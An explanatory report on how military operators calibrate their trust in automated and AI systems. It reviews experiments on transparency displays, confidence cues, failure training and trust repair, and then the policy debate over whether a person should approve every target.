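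The pilot, the engineers and the commander all want the aircraft to avoid the ground, and the pilot who relies on the system bears most of the risk if it fails. Crews that use automated weapons to defend their own ship or battery have the same interest in survival when the threat is real. But if the system mistakes another aircraft for a threat, the people on board bear the consequences of the crew's trust, even though they had no say in whether to switch the system on.

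## Which displays and training help operators calibrate their trust?

F-16 test pilots came to trust automatic ground collision avoidance partly by watching it prevent collisions in repeated tests. Most crews don't get such a long trial. To help them learn when to rely on a system, designers add information to displays and instructors let trainees practise with faults. These measures often raise trust, but an operator can trust a system more without making better decisions.

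Suppose software advises an operator in 100 cases and is right in 80. The operator accepts 70 of the 80 right answers and rejects 10 of the 20 wrong ones, for 80 correct responses. A display that only makes the software more convincing might lead the operator to accept 78 of the right answers and 18 of the wrong ones. The operator would trust the software more but would still respond correctly only 80 times. A display that helps the operator tell right answers from wrong ones might lead the operator to accept 76 right answers and only four wrong ones, for 92 correct responses.

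In the US Army Research Laboratory report *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) classify operators' decisions in much the same way. They add a case that this count leaves out, in which the operator rightly rejects the advice but replaces it with another wrong choice. For example, an operator may see that a planned route is unsafe but not know a safe one.

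A display's usefulness also depends on the operator's time and workload. An air defence crew with 10 seconds to decide can't use a display that takes 20 seconds to read, even if it would improve their decision.

### The three levels of transparency

Transparency is how far a system shows its operator what it is doing, why, and how sure it is. Chen and colleagues divided this information into three levels, which correspond to the three parts of situation awareness (perceiving, understanding and predicting). For a drone that plans its own search of a village, a display might show the following:

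| Level | What the display shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals and proposed actions | The drone will search the northern half first. |
| 2 | Reasoning, and the constraints behind it | Low cloud covers the southern half. |
| 3 | Predicted outcome and its uncertainty | The search will take about 12 minutes, with an 80 percent chance of finding the vehicle. |

Operators do not always need all three levels. When time is short, the proposed action and its likely outcome may be enough. Chen and colleagues also point out that transparency should not always raise trust, because operators should trust the software less if a display shows them it is unreliable.

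Workload was expected to rise with the amount of information, since the operator has more to read. Designers can limit the increase by having the software calculate the chance of success, or by using graphics instead of text. For example, the size of a drone's icon could show how soon it can reach a target.

### Why explanations helped in one task and not in another

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) tested the model with participants who played the operator of a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. Planning software recommended a best plan and a second choice for each mission. Participants completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency, and in three of every eight the software was wrong because of outside information, such as intelligence reports or what the commander wanted.

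Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, used a task that resembles a naval officer's work with radar tracks. They recruited US adults through a website and analysed data from 126 of them. Each participant steered a ship on a screen with six other ships, one of which was hostile. The hostile ship either closed in on the participant's ship or shadowed it by copying its moves. About a quarter of every ship's moves were random, so participants had to remember how each ship responded over many moves to identify the hostile one and its behaviour.

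From the sixth move on, software highlighted the ship most likely to be hostile. Half of the participants also saw a line of text giving the reason, such as for how many recent moves the ship had shadowed them.

| | Planning task, more transparency | Ship task, reason added |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Rose | Rose from 5.03 to 5.49 out of 7 |
| Decisions | Improved | No detectable change |
| Time | No increase in response time | About 0.6 seconds longer on the first move with the text |
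| Workload | No increase | Not rated |

The planning software was right in five missions out of eight at every level of transparency, so the rise in trust does not by itself show better calibration. The improvement in performance is stronger evidence, because participants who accepted every first recommendation would have been right in only five missions out of eight. To do better, they had to recognise some of the bad plans.

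In the ship task, participants who saw the reason for the software's advice followed wrong advice 74 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for those who didn't. This difference could easily be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the reasons helped anyone catch an error. The participants' main problem was using good advice too little. They were right on about half of the trials without the software and on 75 percent with it. The software picked the correct ship 87 percent of the time, so they would probably have scored higher by accepting every highlight.

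The results may differ because the tasks involved different kinds of error. In the planning task, the software went wrong because it lacked outside information, so a participant who saw its reasoning could notice what was missing. In the ship task, the text summarised moves that participants had already watched, including the random ones that could mislead the software. Participants who picked the right ship also named its behaviour correctly about 93 percent of the time, with or without the text, so the text added little to what they had already worked out.

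Patton and colleagues also suspect that the task demanded so much memory that participants had little capacity left to use the text. This is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it because every participant did the same demanding task. Testing it would require an easier version of the task with the same explanations.

Working with the software also did not teach participants to do the task without it. When the researchers removed it for the last two trials, accuracy fell below its starting level. Participants who had seen the reasons scored 50 percent and the others 39 percent, but with only two trials each, the difference was not statistically significant.

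### Confidence that changes with the situation

An operator who knows only that a classifier is right 75 percent of the time will trust it too little over open sea and too much in clutter. Displaying the classifier's current confidence could correct both errors.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a confidence display with 30 instructor pilots in a moving flight simulator. Each pilot flew 28 approaches with software that helped detect and handle ice on the aircraft, which can cause a stall. Fifteen pilots knew only the software's overall reliability, while the other 15 saw a continually updated confidence figure.

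The pilots with the updated figure had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the software's accuracy more precisely. Unlike trust scores, the accuracy estimates are direct evidence of better calibration. However, confidence information made no difference in the 2024 experiment with uncrewed vehicles, in which participants did benefit from seeing the adviser's reasoning.

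The form of the advice also matters. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that described the problem, and nine had a command display that told them what to do. Both displays helped when their information was accurate. When it was wrong, pilots did worse than those without an aid, especially with command displays. A status display is easier to check than a command, because the pilot can compare the reported location of the ice with how the aircraft handles.

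The confidence that software displays can be wrong. If it shows 90 percent confidence for each of 100 labels, about 90 of the labels should be right. Suppose only 60 are right because the ship has sailed into clutter. An operator who matches their trust to the display will follow the labels and make 40 mistakes, even if they would make only 20 working alone. Engineers therefore need to compare stated confidence with actual results in each setting where crews will use the software.

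Operators may also dislike a display that would help them. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) describes tests of an interface, based on the three-level model, for managing uncrewed vehicles. Operators seemed to find the interface less usable when it showed uncertainty, but they performed better and relied more on key parts of it. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Agent Transparency on Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, found that adding uncertainty did not raise trust further. Designers who judge displays by usability or trust ratings might therefore remove information that operators need.

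### Showing confidence only when it will help

Operators can stop noticing information that is always on the screen. *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2023) cites an experiment in which people relied too much on a system even though a reliability indicator was always visible. They stopped when they were given an additional signal. Spoken warnings also become annoying when there are too many.

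Fukuchi and Yamada wrote a program that predicts how likely a person is to hand the next task to an AI system, both with its confidence on display and without. The program compares these predictions with the system's chance of success:

benefit of showing the confidence = |r₀ − p| − |r₁ − p|

Here, p is the system's chance of success, r₀ is the person's predicted chance of relying on it without seeing the confidence, and r₁ is the same chance with the confidence on display. The program shows the figure if the benefit exceeds a chosen threshold. (The inequality printed in the paper points the other way, but this version fits its description and examples.)

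In one case from the experiment, the AI had an 85.4 percent chance of success. The program predicted a 34.9 percent chance that the participant would use the AI without seeing this figure, and a 65.7 percent chance after seeing it. Showing the figure would reduce the gap between the AI's chance of success and the predicted chance of use from 50.5 to 19.7 percentage points. The program showed the figure, and the participant correctly used the AI.

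The experiment involved 52 online workers in Japan and a civilian task. For each of 60 images of distorted letters and numbers, the workers either typed the characters or left the image to the AI. The program selected when to show them the confidence figure. Fukuchi and Yamada compared them with 151 earlier participants, who had seen the figure at random. The earlier participants chose less well when they saw fewer figures, but the number of figures had little effect on how well the 52 workers chose. The researchers had recruited the two groups at different times, so differences between the groups may account for part of the result.

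The program can wrongly predict whether a person will use the AI. One participant saw the AI fail on the first three images and stopped using it. On the fifth image, the program still predicted a 96 percent chance that the participant would use the AI, so it showed nothing. The participant typed the characters manually, although the AI had the right answer.

The program also ignores the person's own skill, as Fukuchi and Yamada acknowledge. Participants were right on 84.4 percent of the images they typed themselves. Someone that accurate on every image should never give the AI an image it has only a 70 percent chance of reading correctly, but the program would steer them toward doing so 70 percent of the time.

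Selective warnings might also mislead military crews. An operator used to seeing a low confidence figure before a bad label may assume that a label without one is safe to trust. If the program fails to predict that the operator needs a warning, the missing figure makes overtrust worse.

### Practising with a system that fails

Trainees who have never seen a system fail have little reason to check it. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested whether experiencing failures during practice leads trainees to check more. They trained 24 engineering students to supervise a simulated life support system on a spacecraft, and analysed data from 23. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check its diagnosis by calling up readings such as tank levels and gas flows.

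The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, it also missed two of the ten faults during practice, and the experimenter told them afterwards which faults they had overlooked. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid worked correctly for the first nine faults, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a false diagnosis for the fourteenth.

| | Warned only | Warned and practised with missed faults |
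|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute when no alarm was showing | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |

Practice with missed faults made students watch the system more closely, and far fewer of them overlooked the first miss in the test than students who had only been warned. But the percentage for each group is based on only about ten people. The students who had only been warned did almost as well on the second miss, so experiencing one failure may have taught them much the same lesson. Practice lets operators learn it in a simulator, where an overlooked fault harms nobody.

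#### Does practice with one fault help with another?

Practice with missed faults did not help students deal with the false diagnosis. Both groups checked about 60 percent of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis, and 74 percent of all students followed the false one. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, trainees who had practised with false diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely when no alarm was showing.

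These results suggest that practice with one kind of failure does little to prepare operators for another, even with the same aid. The students' behaviour was not unreasonable, because they had learned that the aid could miss faults but had never seen it misdiagnose one. Bahner and colleagues regard this ability to trust each function separately as desirable, and recommend that trainees experience failures of every function.

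Instructors can prepare crews only for failures they can foresee. The scenarios that the Army added to Patriot training after 2003 may therefore help crews mainly with failures like those in Iraq. A crew that has practised with a misclassified aircraft might still believe a track when there is no object there.

Teaching operators to check is also not enough. About one in five of the students who followed the false diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to disprove it. They may have needed more practice interpreting the readings. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that experts as well as novices become complacent, that simple practice does not overcome this, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The spacecraft experiment supports a more limited claim, that training can reduce one type of error without eliminating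 it.

Trainers also have to decide how often the system should fail during training. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found in *Misuse of automation* that experiencing failures affected users more strongly than experiencing correct operation. A few failures may therefore be enough to change trainees' behaviour, but they could also teach trainees to trust the system too little. The spacecraft aid missed faults about as often in the test as during practice. If an aid fails in two of ten training exercises but only once in 1,000 uses at sea, its operators may waste time checking it at first. They may also stop checking after months without a failure, which a 100-minute test cannot reveal.

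#### Feedback on each decision

In *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, Shaw (2022) reports a US Air Force-funded experiment in which 161 students supervised four simulated drones. Software labelled vehicles in the drones' photographs as friendly or enemy, and students could look at each photograph for up to 2.5 seconds before deciding. For some students, one drone's labels were 70 percent accurate, while the other three drones' labels were always right.

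Some students learned each drone's accuracy beforehand and received feedback after every response. They gave the inaccurate drone lower trust ratings than the others, whereas uninformed students trusted all four drones about equally. But the informed students' decisions were only slightly more accurate. Because these students received both the accuracy figures and the feedback, the experiment cannot show which improved their trust ratings.

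### Repairing trust after a failure

Operators who have just seen a system fail may refuse to use it even where it still works well. Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, have tested whether a message from the machine can restore operators' trust. In one experiment, reported in *Trust repair in human-agent teams* (Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues, 2021), participants carried out a mission in a game resembling a first-person shooter, and their software teammate failed to detect an approaching enemy. The software then gave an explanation, an expression of regret, both or neither. Trust recovered significantly only when the message expressed regret, and more so when it also gave an explanation.

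*Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* (Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt, 2022) tested apologies in two online studies with 64 civilians and 65 military participants. Participants watched first-person videos of two house searches in which a drone warned them of danger ahead. The drone stated how certain it was in only one of the houses. Halfway through each search, the drone gave wrong advice. Half of the participants then heard an apology that combined regret with an explanation.

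Stating the level of certainty raised trust in both groups. Among the civilians, it also reduced the drop in trust after the wrong advice, and the apology helped trust recover. The researchers found neither effect among the military participants. They suggest that designers take organisational culture into account, since soldiers train to work together in extreme conditions. The comparison is uncertain because the researchers ran the two studies separately, and an effect that is significant in only one group may not differ between the groups. Still, the difference in results is a reason not to assume that an apology that works on civilians will work on a military crew.

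Trust can recover less fully when a failure is explained as a choice than when it is explained as an error. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, a study funded by the Dutch Ministry of Defence, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) had a human or robotic partner lead participants into a hazard during a simulated military mission. The partner then explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk. Participants' ratings of the partner's ability recovered after either explanation, but their ratings of its benevolence and integrity recovered only when it blamed an error. The results did not differ between human and robotic partners.

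A drone that takes a dangerous route because its designers put speed first is working as intended. Its operator has reason to object to the designers' priorities, and explaining the route better does not remove that objection.

#### Why restored trust can do harm

An apology can change how an operator feels about a system, but it doesn't make the system work better. If an apology persuades an operator to accept a classifier's labels in clutter again, the classifier will still be wrong there as often as before. Explanations can also lead operators to trust a system more than they should, as in the experiments with camouflaged soldiers, unless the explanations help them recognise when the system is likely to fail.

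Demonstrated recovery gives operators better grounds for trust, since every correct label is some evidence that the system works. But a short run of successes proves little, particularly if the fault is rare. If faulty software mislabels one contact in ten at random, it will still label ten in a row correctly about 35 percent of the time. The table shows how many correct labels in a row it takes before an unrepaired system would have less than a 5 percent chance of doing so well:

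| Rate of the original fault | Correct labels needed in a row |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |

Those labels also have to come from the conditions in which the fault occurred. A classifier that failed in clutter could get 299 labels right over open sea even if it had not been repaired. Trust may well recover sooner than the evidence justifies. Crews may never see enough contacts under the right conditions to judge a repair for themselves, so they depend on engineers to test it and report the results.

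## Do these findings hold for military systems built on machine learning?

In most experiments on trust, researchers fix an aid's error rate in advance, but military crews increasingly supervise software that learns from examples. Engineers build such a classifier by showing a program thousands of labelled images, and the program adjusts many numerical weights until its answers match the labels. Because nobody writes down what a tank looks like, engineers can't inspect the program and list the tanks it will miss.

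Findings about how people react to failures should mostly hold for machine-learning systems, because the people have not changed. Remedies that depend on knowing a machine's errors beforehand are less certain to work.

### Errors that nobody foresaw

A classifier trained on photographs in which most tanks stood on sand may partly learn to recognise sand. It might then miss a tank on a road, even if any soldier could see the tank. In experiments by Madhavan and colleagues, errors on easy tasks were especially damaging to trust, and that should also be true of errors like this one. But engineers cannot explain an error they have not found, or let crews practise with it. Students who practised with one kind of fault were no better at catching another, so there is little reason to expect practice with known errors to prepare crews for unknown ones.

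Learned software can also surprise its operator with a correct action. In War on the Rocks' *A Rulebook for Surprises*, a test pilot describes supervising the software that flies the US Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to accompany crewed fighters. On its first live flight, the software had to hold an altitude and airspeed inside a marked area and decide which way to turn. It made an inappropriate turn, and the pilot commanded a preplanned heading to reduce the risk of a collision. In a hypothetical patrol, one corner of the area closes and the software cuts across instead of following the new boundary, a route that may cover more ground.

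Existing procedures treat unexpected behaviour as a fault. The pilot wants operators to judge each instance on its merits, using a manual that rates how difficult each task is for the software and helps them compare the day's conditions with those in the software's training.

An operator can be right to stop a surprising manoeuvre even if most such manoeuvres are correct. Suppose 80 percent are correct, stopping a correct one loses 1 point, and letting a wrong one continue loses 10. An operator who stops them all loses an average of 0.8 points per manoeuvre, and one who stops none loses 2. If the operator can't tell correct manoeuvres from wrong ones, letting the software continue is better only when more than about 91 percent are correct. Dekarske and colleagues' work suggests that people will trust efficient but puzzling behaviour less than it deserves. No one has tested whether training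 can teach crews to tell a clever manoeuvre from a faulty one.

### When conditions drift

A classifier trained on summer images may do worse in snow or after the enemy repaints its trucks. Engineers call such a change in conditions drift. No part has failed, and the software may keep displaying high confidence. A confidence display like the one that helped pilots with icing would then mislead its users.

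People were poor at noticing gradual changes even in short experiments. Participants in the colour task by Holland and colleagues adjusted their reliance somewhat as the aid's reliability changed, but their trust did not detectably track those changes. The sessions lasted a few hundred trials, so they did not test how people respond to a decline over months of service.

Even an attentive crew may not have enough information to notice drift. Suppose a classifier's accuracy falls from 90 to 80 percent, and the crew then learns whether 50 of its labels were correct, which is more than many crews will ever learn. The crew would expect five errors at the old accuracy and ten at the new one. If it raises the alarm at ten or more errors, it will detect the decline only about 56 percent of the time.

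Somebody therefore has to monitor accuracy across many crews. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects for an October 2026 report. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials from three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, so officials may still arrange this monitoring.

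### When an update changes the errors

The railway signallers had years to learn where their automation failed. An update to machine-learning software can make such experience obsolete. The table uses the earlier example of a classifier that does well at sea and badly in clutter. Its operator is right 80 percent of the time alone and has learned to accept its labels only at sea. The figures are invented, with half of the contacts at sea and half in clutter.

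| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right at sea | 90% | 75% |
| Classifier right in clutter | 60% | 90% |
| Classifier right overall | 75% | 82.5% |
| Operator right, with the old habit | 85% | 77.5% |

The software improves by 7.5 points, but the operator's results get worse by the same amount and are now worse than the operator would achieve alone. Ignoring the labels at sea and accepting them in clutter would restore the 85 percent, but the operator first has to find out that the pattern has reversed. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, also showed outside the military that an update can make an AI system more accurate but the people using it less accurate. Lee and Moray found that trust has inertia, which suggests that operators' habits would lag behind an update. How long trained military crews would take to adjust is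 an open question.

All versions of the collaborative combat aircraft use a common core of autonomy software, so a defect may affect every aircraft at once. In the study by Lyons and colleagues, fighter pilots kept trusting the other drones after one lagged behind. Pilots who respond the same way to a defect in the shared software might trust the other aircraft too much.

### Errors that an enemy provokes

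An opponent can look for disguises that fool a classifier and save them for the attacks that matter. A classifier might correctly classify 95 percent of ordinary contacts but only 40 percent of disguised ones. If one contact in 20 were disguised, it would still be right about 92 percent of the time, so the crew could barely tell from its overall record that disguises were fooling it.

An enemy could also send cheap decoys to make a crew tired of alarms. Dixon and colleagues found that false alarms made people less willing to act on alarms and to rely on the system when it was silent, and nothing about machine learning makes that less likely. But the experiments were based on the assumption that past accuracy is a fair guide to the next case, and it is a poor guide when the enemy picks that case. The laboratory aids also did not adapt to exploit their users' habits. Research on trust so far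 provides little guidance on how a crew should calibrate its trust against an opponent who adapts to exploit its habits.

### Opinions about weapons, and behaviour with them

Much of the evidence on military personnel and AI consists of their opinions about weapons they have never used. Jai Galliott and Austin Wyatt surveyed nearly 1,000 cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy for *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020). Most were unwilling to deploy alongside fully autonomous lethal weapons. That matters for recruitment and morale, but a cadet who dislikes the idea of such a weapon may still accept its target labels in combat. In a 2023 survey experiment with the US public, Sarah Kreps and colleagues proposed that people's willingness to use AI, including in armed drones, can exceed their trust in it.

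In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn measured how 9,000 adults in nine countries behaved when they had to identify aircraft and could use advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task and whether the adviser was described as highly competent also affected the results.

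The participants were members of the public doing an online task in which nobody could be harmed. The researchers also did not experimentally vary participants' knowledge of AI, so people who knew more may have differed in other ways. Still, the pattern suggests that a short course on AI might replace soldiers' undertrust with overtrust. Trainers could check for this by measuring how often trainees accept wrong advice before and after the course.

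### What the Pentagon's trust centre has found

The Pentagon founded the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) in 2023 to develop ways of assuring that AI systems are trustworthy, with an emphasis on how people work with them. An Army laboratory took on the part concerning armed systems. In Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, it describes data from 114 soldiers at six events:

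| Event | Soldiers | Contact with the systems |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop wargame | 13 | Planned attacks using robots projected for 2030 and 2040 |
| Demonstration | 10 | Handled drones and watched live fire |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Operated a simulated armed drone and four-legged robot |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Used real systems with simulated munitions |
| Engineering event | 23 | Worked with a four-legged robot and AI planning software |
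| Live fire | 24 | Used armed drones or an armed four-legged robot on practice targets |

The wargame could record only opinions about hypothetical weapons. The later events were much closer to combat but had equipment failures. The drone exercise ended when all three drones had broken. The four-legged robot malfunctioned, and only four of its six operators aligned its weapon and completed a round of practice. Mezzacappa and colleagues call the broken drones an important data point on trust, but do not report how the soldiers' trust changed.

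The researchers also wrote a new questionnaire, because existing ones come mostly from civilians or from young military personnel with little operational experience. It asked soldiers to compare AI with a "battle buddy" at tasks such as providing covering fire and avoiding friendly fire. A statistical analysis grouped the answers into four factors, three of which concerned how well the device worked, how dangerous it was and how it compared with a soldier. The fourth made little sense. The researchers concluded that this version may not measure trust clearly, partly because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once.

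The researchers were still analysing their recordings of soldiers planning and fighting with the systems, and the paper gives no trust scores. Its main contribution so far is a way of collecting data in realistic exercises. It does not yet show whether soldiers trust a weapon built on machine learning too much or too little.

### Will airmen trust AI agents?

The Air Force wants more than 150 collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) by the end of the decade, according to ExecutiveGov's *How the Air Force Is Deploying AI*. It also wants AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little direction, to help commanders plan. In September 2026, people began publicly debating whether airmen would accept these agents. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reports that making leaders and operators comfortable with agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions. Stassis (2026), in *Trust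 between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*, reports that in July 2026 former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall called simulations and exercises the key to operators' trust in CCAs.

However, operators can feel comfortable with a system even when their trust in it is poorly calibrated. At an Air Force conference that month, Michael Hiatt of the weapons company Epirus spoke about defending against massed drones with only seconds to act. *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) reports that he wanted crews to trust that a directed-energy weapon would stop the drones, which he called "physics fact", and that he expected people eventually to move outside the loop. Physics may justify trusting the weapon to destroy what it hits, but it doesn't ensure that the software has identified the right object. Misidentification was the problem when Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft. Hiatt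 also has a commercial interest in crews using the weapon.

In Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), Owen Daniels of Georgetown University argues that service members need to understand AI systems' limits and recognise when it may be wrong to delegate a decision. The Pentagon office responsible for promoting this knowledge had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. The GAO also found 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan incomplete in April.

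The organisations that buy and build autonomous systems are growing. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). By December, a Pentagon memo had set near-term deadlines for establishing it, according to Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

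### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not require a person to approve every target. The original 2012 version defined an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator" (quoted by the Federation of American Scientists). The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023. Horowitz, who then directed a Pentagon policy office, told Breaking Defense (2023) and other reporters that the revision was "not a major policy change".

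The 2023 policy requires reviews to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An officer might do so by approving each target, or by deciding where and when to launch a weapon that then selects its own targets. In the second case, calibration means judging before launch how the weapon will behave in that area, because there may be no later chance to correct it.

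On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. His order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), also calls for training on what AI can and cannot do. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and its results and take corrective action, which is close to manageability but leaves out the time available. In a letter to Hegseth a week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) expressed concern that a hasty revision could shorten testing or limit operators' ability to exercise judgement.

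The deadline fell on 3 September. It is unclear from public reporting whether the Pentagon has issued the new text, so the 2023 wording may be out of date.

### Should a person approve every target?

Supporters of looser rules argue that waiting for a person to decide can mean losing the fight. The US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, describes the unpublished text. The doctrine envisions AI starting actions while people monitor them, and suggests that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, but this describes current practice rather than the future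 the doctrine envisions.

According to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts the link to their operators. British officials are considering dropping the requirement that humans always choose targets, and one of them said that adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop".

When the link is cut, nobody can correct the drone's errors, however well trained the operator is. The risk then depends on how often the drone errs and whom it could hit, so the argument for autonomy is much stronger for a drone sent against vehicles in an empty area than for one sent into a town. An adversary that doesn't wait for human approval may act faster, but this does not show that removing approval would improve decisions.

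Critics doubt that people can check AI output as quickly as it is produced. Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). In a 2025 Air Force experiment, two AI systems produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 battlefield problems within an hour. Spending ten seconds on each would take a person almost 17 hours. A commander who does not read them all has to trust the software's ranking.

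When officers review targets faster, their errors can rise faster than the number of targets they review. In a hypothetical example, 5 percent of proposed targets are wrong. An officer who reviews ten an hour catches 60 percent of the errors and approves one wrong target every five hours. An officer who reviews 120 an hour catches 10 percent and approves 5.4 wrong targets every hour, which is 27 times as many mistakes for 12 times as many targets.

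That example can support either side. Critics would have the officer take more time, while supporters could reply that an approval step that catches one error in ten mostly adds delay. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had the authority to hold fire, but this gave little protection because they had no reliable second source to check the label against.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former Army Ranger platoon leader, uses his own mistake to argue that in close combat a machine should inform the decision but not make it. During a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that enemies were approaching. He authorised fire at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks AI that flagged contradictions might have helped. His story is good evidence that people err when all their information agrees,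 but weaker evidence that a machine would do worse.

Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work in the air or on the open ocean, where there is less clutter. The Patriot and Gettysburg shootdowns are reasons for caution even there, because an uncluttered sky did not help crews whose identification equipment had failed.

The AI company Anthropic also opposed looser rules. It refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon responded with coercive measures in February and March 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons. The company also insisted that humans should make the final decision to use force.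 Better test results could answer the objection about reliability without necessarily resolving who should make that decision.

### What experiments can and cannot settle

Researchers could test much of what the two sides assert. They could plant known errors among an AI system's proposed targets, vary the time officers have to review each one, and count how many errors the officers catch and how many correct targets they reject. The test would require trained crews, the actual software, and an opposing team that tries to deceive it. Researchers would also have to repeat the test after major software updates. If officers caught almost none of the errors at combat speed, officials could no longer describe the officers' approval as an effective check.

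Officials would still have to decide how to respond to the result. They could slow the process, confine the weapon to places without civilians, or accept more errors in return for speed. The choice depends on the law and on how they weigh the lives of their own forces against those of others.

An experiment also cannot define "appropriate" judgement. Forty-two states called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website, while NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Governments might disagree about whether it is enough for operators to catch 60 percent of a system's errors. UN Secretary-General António Guterres calls lethal autonomous weapons "morally repugnant", an objection that would apply even if they made fewer mistakes than soldiers. A government may also want a person to approve each strike so that someone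 is answerable for it, even if that person rarely catches an error.
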